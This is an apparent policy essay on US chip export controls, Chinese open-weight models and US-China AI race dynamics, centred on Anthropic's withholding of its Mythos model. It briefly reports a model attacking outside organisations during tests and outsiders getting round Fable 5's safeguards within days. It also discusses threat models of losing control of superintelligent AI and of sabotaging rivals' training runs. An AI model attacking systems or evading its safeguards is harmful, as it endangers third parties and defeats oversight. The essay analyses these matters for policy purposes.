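The expected delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 make it possible to run the test in reverse. If competition from open models discourages investment, OpenAI and Anthropic should expand their training plans relative to Google's when they learn of the delays. The comparison would have to account for any chips that American developers take over from Chinese companies in Asian data centres.

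## Would a leader use a longer lead to be more careful?

If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 come out months late, the leading American developers will have more time before a Chinese model catches up with theirs. Some supporters of chip controls hope the leaders will spend part of that time on safety. The best known is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose company also provided the best test of the idea. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release. It kept models of that class from the public for about two months but continued to develop new models during that time.

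### The argument for buying time

Amodei made the argument in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. If the United States and China are level at every stage, each has economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither can stop to check its models without falling behind. If the United States is two years ahead, its developers might spend six months of that lead on making their models safe and still be 18 months ahead.

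A developer that is only weeks ahead can't use its lead to be more careful, because some safety work takes time however many people do it. Testers need a finished model to test, repairing a fault takes more training, and then the testers have to start again. Suppose each round of testing and repair takes six weeks and a model needs three rounds. A leader that is a year ahead finishes after 18 weeks with almost eight months left, while one that is five weeks ahead loses its lead before the first round is over.

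Amodei saw two ways to get ahead: going faster and holding back a rival. Going faster uses up time a developer could have spent being careful, while holding back a rival gives it more time. He therefore presented export controls as a partial way out of the trade-off between speed and caution, though he added that the attempt might be futile.

A lead could also make it easier to pass safety laws. Opponents of American AI bills argued that if the United States slowed down, China would jump ahead, and Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct". The argument is weaker when China is far behind. A law would bind all American developers, so none would fall behind the others by being careful.

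### Getting a lead and spending it

Amodei argues that export controls create a lead and that developers will use that lead for safety. In his published essays, he writes much more about the lead than about how developers would use it.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 about a week after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. He argued that smugglers could hide a $1 billion chip trade but hardly a $100 billion one, so well-enforced controls could leave the United States and its allies as the only countries with such AI.

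That essay does not propose using any of the lead for safety. Amodei wrote instead that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones. A country that wanted a lasting lead would have to keep pushing ahead.

Amodei joined the two claims a year later in another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that chip controls would slow autocracies down for a few years, giving democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Common standards and laws would restrain the race between companies within democracies. He expected this to slow AI development only slightly, since he thought it impossible to stop it or slow it substantially. He also wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and regulation of the kind he wanted.

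In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic estimated that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted against both chip smuggling and distillation. Anthropic called such a lead "enormously advantageous" and said it would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. This benefit is different from giving developers time to test their own models.

By mid-2026 the American lead was much shorter than the two years in Amodei's example. In a July post for Anthropic, he wrote that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Chip controls may still have kept the gap from closing altogether.

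The argument also fits chip controls better than a ban on using open-weight models, because a ban leaves the follower's technology as good as before. Amodei wrote in the July post that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. He thought it would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or foreign armies. A ban could still fund some caution by making a leader's income last longer, as in the earlier example of a $2.0 billion upgrade.

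### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and called it "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws. It published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software, could use the model.

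About 50 organisations took part at first. Within two months, they had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own code. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

The public got a model of this class a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, released on June 9, passed risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The general release came about two months after the announcement. The full delay was somewhat longer, because a leak had revealed the model's existence in March.

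Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview but did not announce any pause in training. When it announced the model, its newest public model was Opus 4.6. It released Opus 4.7 later in April, had Opus 4.8 on sale by June 2, and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Work on better models therefore continued, though outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5 came from a new large training run or from more training of an existing model.

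Delaying a release and delaying training reduce different risks. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public made it harder for criminals to use and gave defenders time to repair their software. The delay did not reduce the risks from what a model might do inside the company. That summer, Anthropic reported attacks on three outside organisations that happened during tests, so a later release date would not have prevented them.

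### Why the delay ended

Anthropic said it could make the general release because its safeguards were "now robust enough". Yet a week earlier, on June 2, it had written that no developer it knew of, including itself, had safeguards that were strong and precise enough. Both statements can be true if Anthropic gave up some precision, since less precise safeguards are easier to build. It deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, so they also diverted harmless requests.

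In its published safety document for the models, Anthropic called the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Amazon researchers found a way around some of them almost immediately, which led to the government's order of June 12. Two months of work had produced good safeguards, but they still needed repair within days of public release.

There is little evidence that a Chinese follower forced the release. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which left it at least half a year by its own forecast. Kimi K3 was still five weeks away and was much weaker at hacking than the best closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and Moonshot published its weights on November 4. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first follower to catch up, Anthropic had a lead of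 about seven months from April and used two of them, slightly more than the quarter of the lead in Amodei's example.

Commercial reasons may have mattered more. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so every month of delay postponed sales of the company's most expensive product. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. Anthropic also had a close American competitor in OpenAI, which had released GPT-5.5 in April. The timing fits all of these explanations, including Anthropic's own, so it doesn't show which one led to the release.

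The episode is still evidence that a leader will sometimes give up revenue for safety. Anthropic waited even though an American rival was close behind, which the simplest race models would not predict. Axios reported that OpenAI, too, gave only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities. Neither company had a long lead over the other, and no law required them to hold anything back. But the danger was unusually easy to demonstrate, and customers could still buy other models from both companies.

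### Other uses for a lead

A chip control aimed at China leaves American developers racing each other. Amodei answered, in the interview and again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that a single law could cover all of them. His argument for controls therefore depends on Congress passing such a law, because tighter controls alone would still leave each American developer worrying about the others.

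A leader can also turn extra time or money into a more capable model. Amodei's 2025 essay describes how this happens when training gets cheaper. If a new method lets a developer reach a given score for $5 million instead of $10 million, the developer still spends the full $10 million, or more, on a smarter model, because smarter models are worth so much. Developers would probably spend the extra income from a longer lead the same way.

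If AI sped up AI research, a leader would lose even more progress by waiting. Suppose its best model lets its researchers do 15 months of work in a year. Pausing research for four months would then lose it five months of progress instead of four. As its models improved, it would lose more progress with each month of caution, even though better models need the most checking.

The argument also doesn't specify when a leader should use its lead. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that Amodei's decisive period was 2026 to 2027 in the first essay, while Anthropic's later paper looked ahead to 2028. The two aren't strictly inconsistent, since the paper describes who might be leading by 2028 and still expects such AI soon. But a developer that always expects the decisive moment in a year or two has a reason to save its lead for then.

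Developers' own promises haven't been a reliable safeguard. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat that July. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives developers a reason to loosen them further.

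These retreats came as the lead over Chinese developers was shrinking, at least on AISI's cyber tasks, as the lead-time argument would predict. But OpenAI had already cut some safety testing from months to days in April 2025, when the lead was longer, which fits the argument less well. The length of the lead may have had little to do with either change, since there are so few cases and competition among American companies was growing at the same time.

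### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories argue that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They object that it warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

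The organisers' reasoning is more specific. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three charges from their announcement:

- Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed, so signing did not imply support for slowing AI development.

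The charges matter because the lead-time argument relies on the leader to stop pushing ahead at some point. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A developer that thinks this way could always find a reason to extend its lead instead of using it to be more careful. The statement describes Anthropic's competitors as racing too, and singles out Anthropic because of how the company presents itself, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than they are.

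Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, published a longer criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares is unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues that a company that does so has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that force the choice. By that standard, a longer lead is valuable only if the leader uses it to end the race.

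Ten days after the statement, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's approach in a comment for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially. The comment is a general defence that doesn't address the three charges individually.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that a rigid list of safety requirements can lead a company to spend most of its effort on things that turn out to matter little, while missing the biggest risks. Anthropic had experienced this with its own safety policy. That is a good reason to revise such a policy, but it doesn't explain why a promise to pause should depend on competitors.

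Amodei pointed to Anthropic's support for safety laws in California, New York and Illinois and to its proposal for mandatory testing. This record doesn't settle the charge about lobbying, because a company can support one bill and try to weaken another, or do both to the same bill.

### How many leaders would have to slow down?

How long a leader can pause without being overtaken depends on its lead over the nearest rival that keeps going. Suppose developer A is one month ahead of B, another American company, and four months ahead of C, a Chinese one. A chip control delays C by three months. The table shows A's position after a three-month pause, assuming that developers that don't pause keep advancing at the usual speed.

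| | Only A pauses | A and B both pause |
|---|---|---|
| No chip control | 2 months behind B, 1 month ahead of C | 1 month ahead of both |
| Chip control | 2 months behind B, 4 months ahead of C | 1 month ahead of B, 4 months ahead of C |

If A pauses alone, it falls behind B with or without the control. If both pause, the control raises their safety margin over C from almost nothing to several months. A chip control therefore gives developers little extra room for caution unless all those near the front slow down together.

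In spring 2026, a pause would have had to include at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models were almost level. Meta was not far behind and could have overtaken them during the pause, so it would have had to join too. In Gan's model, one developer that follows the common rule alone reduces risk only about a quarter as much as all three would together.

Some leaders have asked for a joint slowdown. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic was advocating a global, synchronised way to slow frontier development as it released Fable 5. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed a coordinated pause. But the accord that six American companies signed that month set no limit on speed, and by early December they had announced no agreement to slow down.

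One developer acting alone can achieve more when the danger comes from misuse. A software flaw that a Glasswing partner repairs stays repaired, whichever company's model a criminal later uses, so Anthropic could provide this benefit even if OpenAI did not wait. The size of the benefit depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had time to fix, and Anthropic wrote that checking and patching had become the slowest part of the work.

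### Who could check?

Customers notice when a developer delays a release, but a pause in training is much harder to see from outside, because a data centre can stop training a new model and still run at full capacity to serve customers or carry out experiments. So competitors would have to trust each other or let someone inspect how each company uses its chips.

Amodei's June essay proposes outside testing for all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A government agency or government-authorised private organisations would assess four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block an unsafe model or reverse its release. This would let competitors see that everyone's models had passed the same tests.

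However, it would check models, not the speed of training. A developer could train its next model while one was waiting for approval, as Anthropic did during Project Glasswing. To confirm a slowdown, an inspector would need records of the company's computing use and the legal authority to demand them. The state laws that Anthropic supported, which Amodei describes as transparency laws, require developers to disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents, but they do not set a pace for development.

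With its order against Fable 5, the US government showed that it can stop a closed model within hours. Developers might not trust an inspector with that power, because the government had not published a standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand.

### How many months does safety work need?

Most of the safety work that leading developers have described took weeks, not years.

| Safety work | How long it took |
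|---|---|
| Testing of OpenAI's o3 by some outside testers, 2025 | Less than a week |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| New filter for Fable 5 and its return to the market, 2026 | 19 days |
| OpenAI's last delay to gpt-oss for more tests, 2025 | 24 days |
| Safeguards for the public release of a Mythos-class model, 2026 | About 2 months |

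A developer could fit any of these into a lead of three or four months. So the leaders of 2026 were probably already far enough ahead of Chinese followers to work on safeguards against misuse, and a longer lead would mainly have meant losing less by waiting. But these times are what developers chose to spend, and the work may have needed longer. OpenAI's testers had only days for o3, and outsiders got around some of Fable 5's safeguards in a matter of days.

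Making sure that an AI system more capable than its developers will not act against them is an unsolved research problem, and nobody knows how long it would take. Amodei gave six months as an illustration, not an estimate. In Gan's main case, the dangerous period is 51 months longer under the common rule than in a race between three developers.

Even Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead is less than half of those 51 months. If developers used a quarter of that lead for safety, as in Amodei's example, they would have three to six months of safety work. In 2026, their lead over Chinese open-weight models was three to four months, and a quarter of that is at most one month.

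The new chip rule might add to that. If Moonshot took 12 months between major releases instead of six, and no other follower filled the gap, the leaders would gain about three months on average. A leader that used a quarter of that time for testing could test for roughly three more weeks. A leader that used all of it could repeat the Mythos delay once, with a month left over.

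## Do these measures strengthen or weaken the race between states?

Chip controls that lengthen American developers' lead also lengthen the United States' lead over China. A company has good reason to drop a training run if it can't expect to recover the cost, but the Chinese government may pay for one anyway if it expects advanced AI to decide which country is militarily dominant, because it would fear what a rival would do with the technology. A measure that reduces competition between companies can therefore intensify it between states, and the reverse is also possible.

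### When a free model draws a government in

In Taylor's model, free models discourage training runs by reducing what a new model can earn, but they also make new models cheaper to develop. A company has to weigh both effects, while a government may hardly care about the lost revenue.

One objection to Taylor's conclusion is based on this difference. A government that considers itself hopelessly behind might give up on the race and spend its money on other ways to protect itself. If a leading developer then published a strong model, the government's researchers could learn enough from it to get close to the frontier, and catching up would look worth the money.

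Suppose a government values a decisive lead in AI at $1 trillion, and a serious attempt to win it costs $100 billion. With a 5% chance of success, the attempt is worth $50 billion, so the government stays out. If a free model raises the chance to 15%, the attempt is worth $150 billion and the government joins the race. Suppose a company could also earn $1 trillion in sales by winning. The free model raises its chance to 15% too but halves the sales, so the attempt is worth only $75 billion and the company stays out.

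The opposite argument is that giving everyone access to strong models makes a lead less valuable and less frightening. If free models stay close to the frontier, the winner stays ahead for only a few months, and other countries have less reason to fear being shut out. In the example, if success gave the government a decisive lead only half the time, the attempt would again be worth $75 billion and the government would stay out too. The argument holds only while someone keeps publishing models that good. It also fails if a few months' lead is decisive, which it could be if AI systems rapidly improved themselves.

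In 2026, the best open-weight models came from China, which was behind the United States. China's government didn't need K3's weights to learn that Chinese developers could catch up, so an American ban on using K3 would hardly have changed how it saw its chances in the race. A rule that stopped American developers from publishing weights would matter more, because Chinese researchers can learn from American open-weight models.

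K3 probably affected opinion in the United States more. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion recorded the week K3 came out, the analyst Aqib Zakaria said that American AI circles had wrongly believed they were pulling further ahead until K3's release. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the race usually becomes more dangerous when every team knows how capable the others are, and a strong free AI model gives every government that information.

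There is also some evidence that being shut out gives a state a reason to race. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). Two unnamed sources said the authorities feared Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said China needed its own Mythos, though his company sells to the Chinese government and could profit from such a project. Giving Chinese defenders access to Mythos might have reduced their fear, but it would also have given the Chinese state a powerful hacking tool.

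### What a chip control does to each government's choice

In the example, a chip control that lowered the follower's chance of success from 15% back to 5% would take it out of the race. Opponents reply that the follower will also see a control as a sign that the leader wants to hold it back. The follower then has less reason to trust any promise of restraint and more reason to make its own chips.

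*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) doesn't discuss chip controls, but it provides a way to compare these effects. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race to build it usually assume that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing extremely dangerous. A rival might go to war to stop the project, or the developers might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would hold enough power to overthrow their own country's democracy.

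If these dangers are serious enough, a government would rather hold back than win, as long as its rival holds back too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They give each government a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a government does best by racing while its rival holds back.

In the trust dilemma, a government should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With these payoffs, it needs to be only about 11% sure. The required confidence rises as the advantage of mutual restraint over a race shrinks. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the government has to be 50% sure.

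Suppose restraint is worth 3 and a chip control halves what the follower can expect from racing.

| Outcome for the follower | No chip control | Chip control |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only the follower races | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the leader races | 0 | 0 |
| How sure the follower must be that the leader will hold back | 50% | 20% |

Without an export control, a follower that is 40% sure the leader will show restraint races. With the control, the same follower holds back, even if its confidence drops to 30%. But if the follower was 60% sure at first and the control reduces this to 15%, the control starts a race that would not otherwise have happened. The result depends on whether the control damages the follower's prospects in the race more than its trust in the leader, and nobody can measure how much Beijing trusts Washington.

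The control also makes racing more attractive to the leader if the leader expects to win more easily. Suppose the control raises the leader's payoff from racing alone from 2 to 2.5, and its payoff when both race from 1 to 1.5. The leader then has to be 75% sure that the follower will hold back, instead of 50%, before holding back itself. If racing alone became worth more than 3, the payoff when both hold back, no assurance from the follower would be enough, and the leader would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

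A leader that races out of fear could react in the opposite way. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence. A chip control that reduced China's chance to 5% would reverse that decision, because holding back would then be safer. Chip controls are therefore most likely to calm a leader that mainly wants to avoid being overtaken, but they could encourage one that wants to dominate.

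### Could a long lead provoke an attack?

Amodei's example of a two-year lead assumes that China waits while American developers make their models safe. Katzke and Futerman doubt that China would wait. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can strike back after an attack. If superintelligence could take away that ability, a country about to lose it would have a reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories first.

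They see three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals haven't realised how important superintelligence is. But then the country has no rival to race against.
- It keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because rivals can observe its data centres, energy use and supply chains, and can spy on its researchers.
- Its rivals still think they can win, so they don't risk an attack. This requires a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

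Chip controls work against the last of these conditions. A longer American lead is supposed to leave time for caution, but it would also take away China's hope of winning. If a lead is decisive, the United States can't easily keep a safe lead and also keep China calm.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the threat of sabotage to keep rivals in balance. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The three argue that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. A threatened state would first spy on its rival's project, then secretly damage its training runs, then openly attack its computers or power supply, and as a last resort might bomb the data centres. Since each side knows this, neither dares to try for a monopoly, a standoff they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine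 of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless support stricter export controls on chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states, which the threat of sabotage may not deter. Sellers would apply for a licence for each chip, inspectors would check that it stayed at its licensed location, and the chip could report where it was. China also wants to keep such chips from terrorists, so these controls need not be hostile to it. In practice, keeping chips from terrorists is hard to separate from keeping them from China. The example of smuggling in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a facility in Singapore that sends its chips to China.

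Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a project. But Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise sharply if one country's AI were visibly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

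All these arguments depend on governments believing that a lead in AI could be decisive. In 2026 China was only three or four months behind on mostly commercial tasks, so it had little reason to believe this. The danger would grow if chip controls produced the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hoped for, especially if AI systems were doing much of the research by then.

### Would a lead let governments keep their safety rules?

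Abiri criticises a different response to foreign competition, in which governments drop safety rules to get ahead. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three mistaken assumptions:

- A lead will last. In fact, AI capabilities spread to rivals within months.
- Rules slow companies down. Well-designed rules often help, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires.
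- Being ahead makes a country safer. Abiri argues that without rules, the same technology helps hackers and makers of biological weapons, and leaves governments less able to control more advanced AI.

If both the United States and China give up their rules, neither gains much ground on the other and both are less safe.

This is an argument against deregulation, and it doesn't apply directly to chip controls, which are meant to slow the spread of capabilities. The two policies can work against each other. Amodei expected a longer lead to weaken the claim that safety laws would let China jump ahead. But if Abiri is right about how quickly rivals catch up, that benefit will be brief, and politicians will repeat the claim whenever a model like K3 comes out.

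### Is China racing?

Chip controls can provoke a race only if one isn't already under way. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't find the secrecy or strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Some of these people believe it, while others may exaggerate the threat because their companies benefit. If Americans keep saying there is a race, China may join one as a result.

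They don't think Washington has consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of the H200. But the November 2026 rule on rented chips has the stated aim of hindering the training of superintelligence, which makes it harder for Beijing to see the controls as ordinary economic competition.

The analysts in ChinaTalk's discussion thought that Chinese officials regarded AI as a normal technology like the internet, which a government wants to be as cheap and widespread as possible, with good cybersecurity. The host, Jordan Schneider, added that a government with such a long time horizon doesn't urgently need American chips and can tell companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to wait for Chinese ones.

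China was pursuing self-reliance in chips long before the AI controls. It set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chip exports. The third fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly two and a half times as much as the first. The controls added to this effort by giving Chinese companies a much better reason to buy domestic chips, even inferior ones.

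### How open does China want to be?

Within days of K3's launch in July 2026, President Xi Jinping committed China to open source in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The speech gave a general direction but set no rules.

The ChinaTalk analysts disagreed about what Xi meant. Lily Ottinger, who had visited Chinese developers, thought Xi was assuring them that the government was on their side. Zakaria suspected a warning to companies that wanted to close their models. Schneider compared the speech to Xi's 2017 speech at Davos, where he presented China as open for business, but within weeks China was putting economic pressure on South Korea.

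Openness also has practical benefits for China. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) describes how free models attract users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more users. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Meinhardt and colleagues found that government support had contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open-weight models, but saw no guarantee that the support would continue.

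Other parts of the Chinese government were already considering limits. In the weeks before Xi's speech, the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to three unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times. Two of the sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as crimes against national security, but had not decided what the limits would cover or whether to introduce them.

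In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers of rules. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to register them, more advanced tools would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would be barred from public release or kept within China. An official journal of China's highest court published a summary, but the proposal was not a government decision.

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published the first official text, a draft revision of the country's list of controlled technology exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 more technologies and restrict 26. Of these, 23 concern AI, including language models. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding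 software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The commerce ministry said the revision was routine and not directed at any country.

A few days later, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explained how it understood the draft. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because that would count as a service, but transferring the technology or installing it on foreign servers would count as an export. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the account also said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. The account may reflect official thinking, but its explanation has no legal force and the ministries could still change the draft.

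If the final rules follow this explanation, China could decide which weights American companies may host, even without an American ban. Leading American developers would then face less competition from free weights, partly because of Beijing's rules. Chinese developers could still compete through online services, within the limits of their chip supply.

These steps resemble the American ones, but that doesn't prove Washington provoked them. The reported talks came soon after the American order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and China was clearly worried about Mythos. But China also had its own reasons to act. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, pointed out that Americans without access to the best American models could use a comparable Chinese open-weight model to attack China. Cutting foreigners off from new Chinese models would reduce that risk but could badly damage China's competitiveness.

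A full race between states would probably look more like one of ChinaTalk's three scenarios for Chinese policy, in which the government takes the strongest model for its own use, partly nationalises the developer, and allows only a weakened version to reach the public. Three of the four participants gave this scenario a 15% chance. By October, China had moved some way from unrestricted release, but it was still registering companies to publish their weights.

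### Can chip controls and an agreement coexist?

The Cold War suggests that rival states can cooperate on safety even while one restricts exports to the other. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In those years, Washington and Moscow agreed on several limits to their nuclear weapons, including the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States shared information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. For the same reason, they recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control. This could help China control its AI systems without giving it chips or a stronger model.

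The comparison is weaker for limits on AI development. The Soviet Union could sign a treaty on missiles without giving up the computers it wanted from the West. In AI, chips are both what the United States withholds and what an agreement would have to limit. China might suspect such an agreement would only make its disadvantage permanent.

The United States and China may find it easier to agree on biological weapons. Amodei supports strict chip controls but has also suggested limited cooperation with China on biological risk. An engineered disease could spread to both countries no matter who released it, so each benefits if the other's models refuse to help make one. An agreement could require safeguards and tests without making the two countries equally powerful. Katzke and Futerman also favour separate agreements for dangers like this, because they think a treaty covering all AI is unworkable.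 But users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so an agreement would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of models that could help make such weapons. Both governments have already tried to restrict AI hacking abilities, which makes a narrow rule like this more plausible than it was in 2025.

In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue it in 2027 as president of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The compact would not require the United States to lift its chip controls. Xi's speech used similar language about human control, which also shows how little such language commits anyone to do. Incident reports would help rivals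 learn from each other's accidents, but neither government could use them to find out whether the other was secretly preparing a larger training run.

To pause the race, the two countries would need some way to check each other's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. Katzke and Futerman reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect. In a trust dilemma, each side only has to be sure enough that the other has stopped, and a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that satellites can see. Because inspectors might learn military secrets, they suggest keeping the chips used to train such systems apart from those that armies use.

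Chip controls could make these checks easier at first. As long as most advanced chips come from a few suppliers, outsiders can roughly estimate each country's computing power from sales records. Smuggling makes these estimates less reliable, and a large Chinese chip industry would make them much harder to produce. Better training methods would eventually reduce the number of chips needed, so inspectors would learn less even from an accurate count. If the controls speed up China's move to its own chips, they improve the American position in the short run but leave less time to reach an agreement that depends on counting chips.

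The United States could also offer to relax its controls in exchange for inspections. To accept, China would have to believe that the chips would keep coming after it opened its data centres to inspectors. American policy, which loosened in January 2026 and tightened again in November, gave it little reason to expect this.

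## What do companies and lawmakers propose instead of a ban, and whom would it help?

By the end of July 2026, the leading American AI companies had all publicly opposed a general ban on open-weight models, but they disagreed about what the government should do instead. Anthropic wanted it to slow Chinese developers down and test every capable model. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 200 other companies mainly wanted it to leave open weights alone. In November, two House committees proposed an American open-weight programme and limits on Chinese models in sensitive work.

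| Proposal | Effect on a Chinese follower | Effect on an American leader | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls and action against distillation | Its next model costs more and arrives later | Earns more before a follower catches up | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| No new limits on open weights | Keeps its American users | Free models continue to hold its prices down | Chip and cloud companies, firms that build on open models |
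| American open-weight models, and limits on Chinese ones | Loses some users but little revenue | Faces more free competition at home | American open-weight developers |
| Safety tests for every capable model | Loses sales if its model fails | Loses sales if its model fails | Developers that can pass cheaply |

### Anthropic's three measures

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's position in a post the company published on July 27. His greater fear is that China or another authoritarian state will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This risk has little to do with open weights, because the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army.

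His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for hacking or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave in dangerous ways. Here he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, but he doesn't expect a ban on their use by American businesses to stop attackers. He asked for three other measures:

- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and tougher action against smuggling
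- action against large-scale distillation
- mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He was answering critics such as David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

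That charge remains unsettled even though he rejects a ban, because the first two measures could help Anthropic's business even more than a ban would. An American ban on using Kimi K3 would protect Anthropic's sales only in the United States, while a chip control that made the next Kimi model late or weak would protect them in every country.

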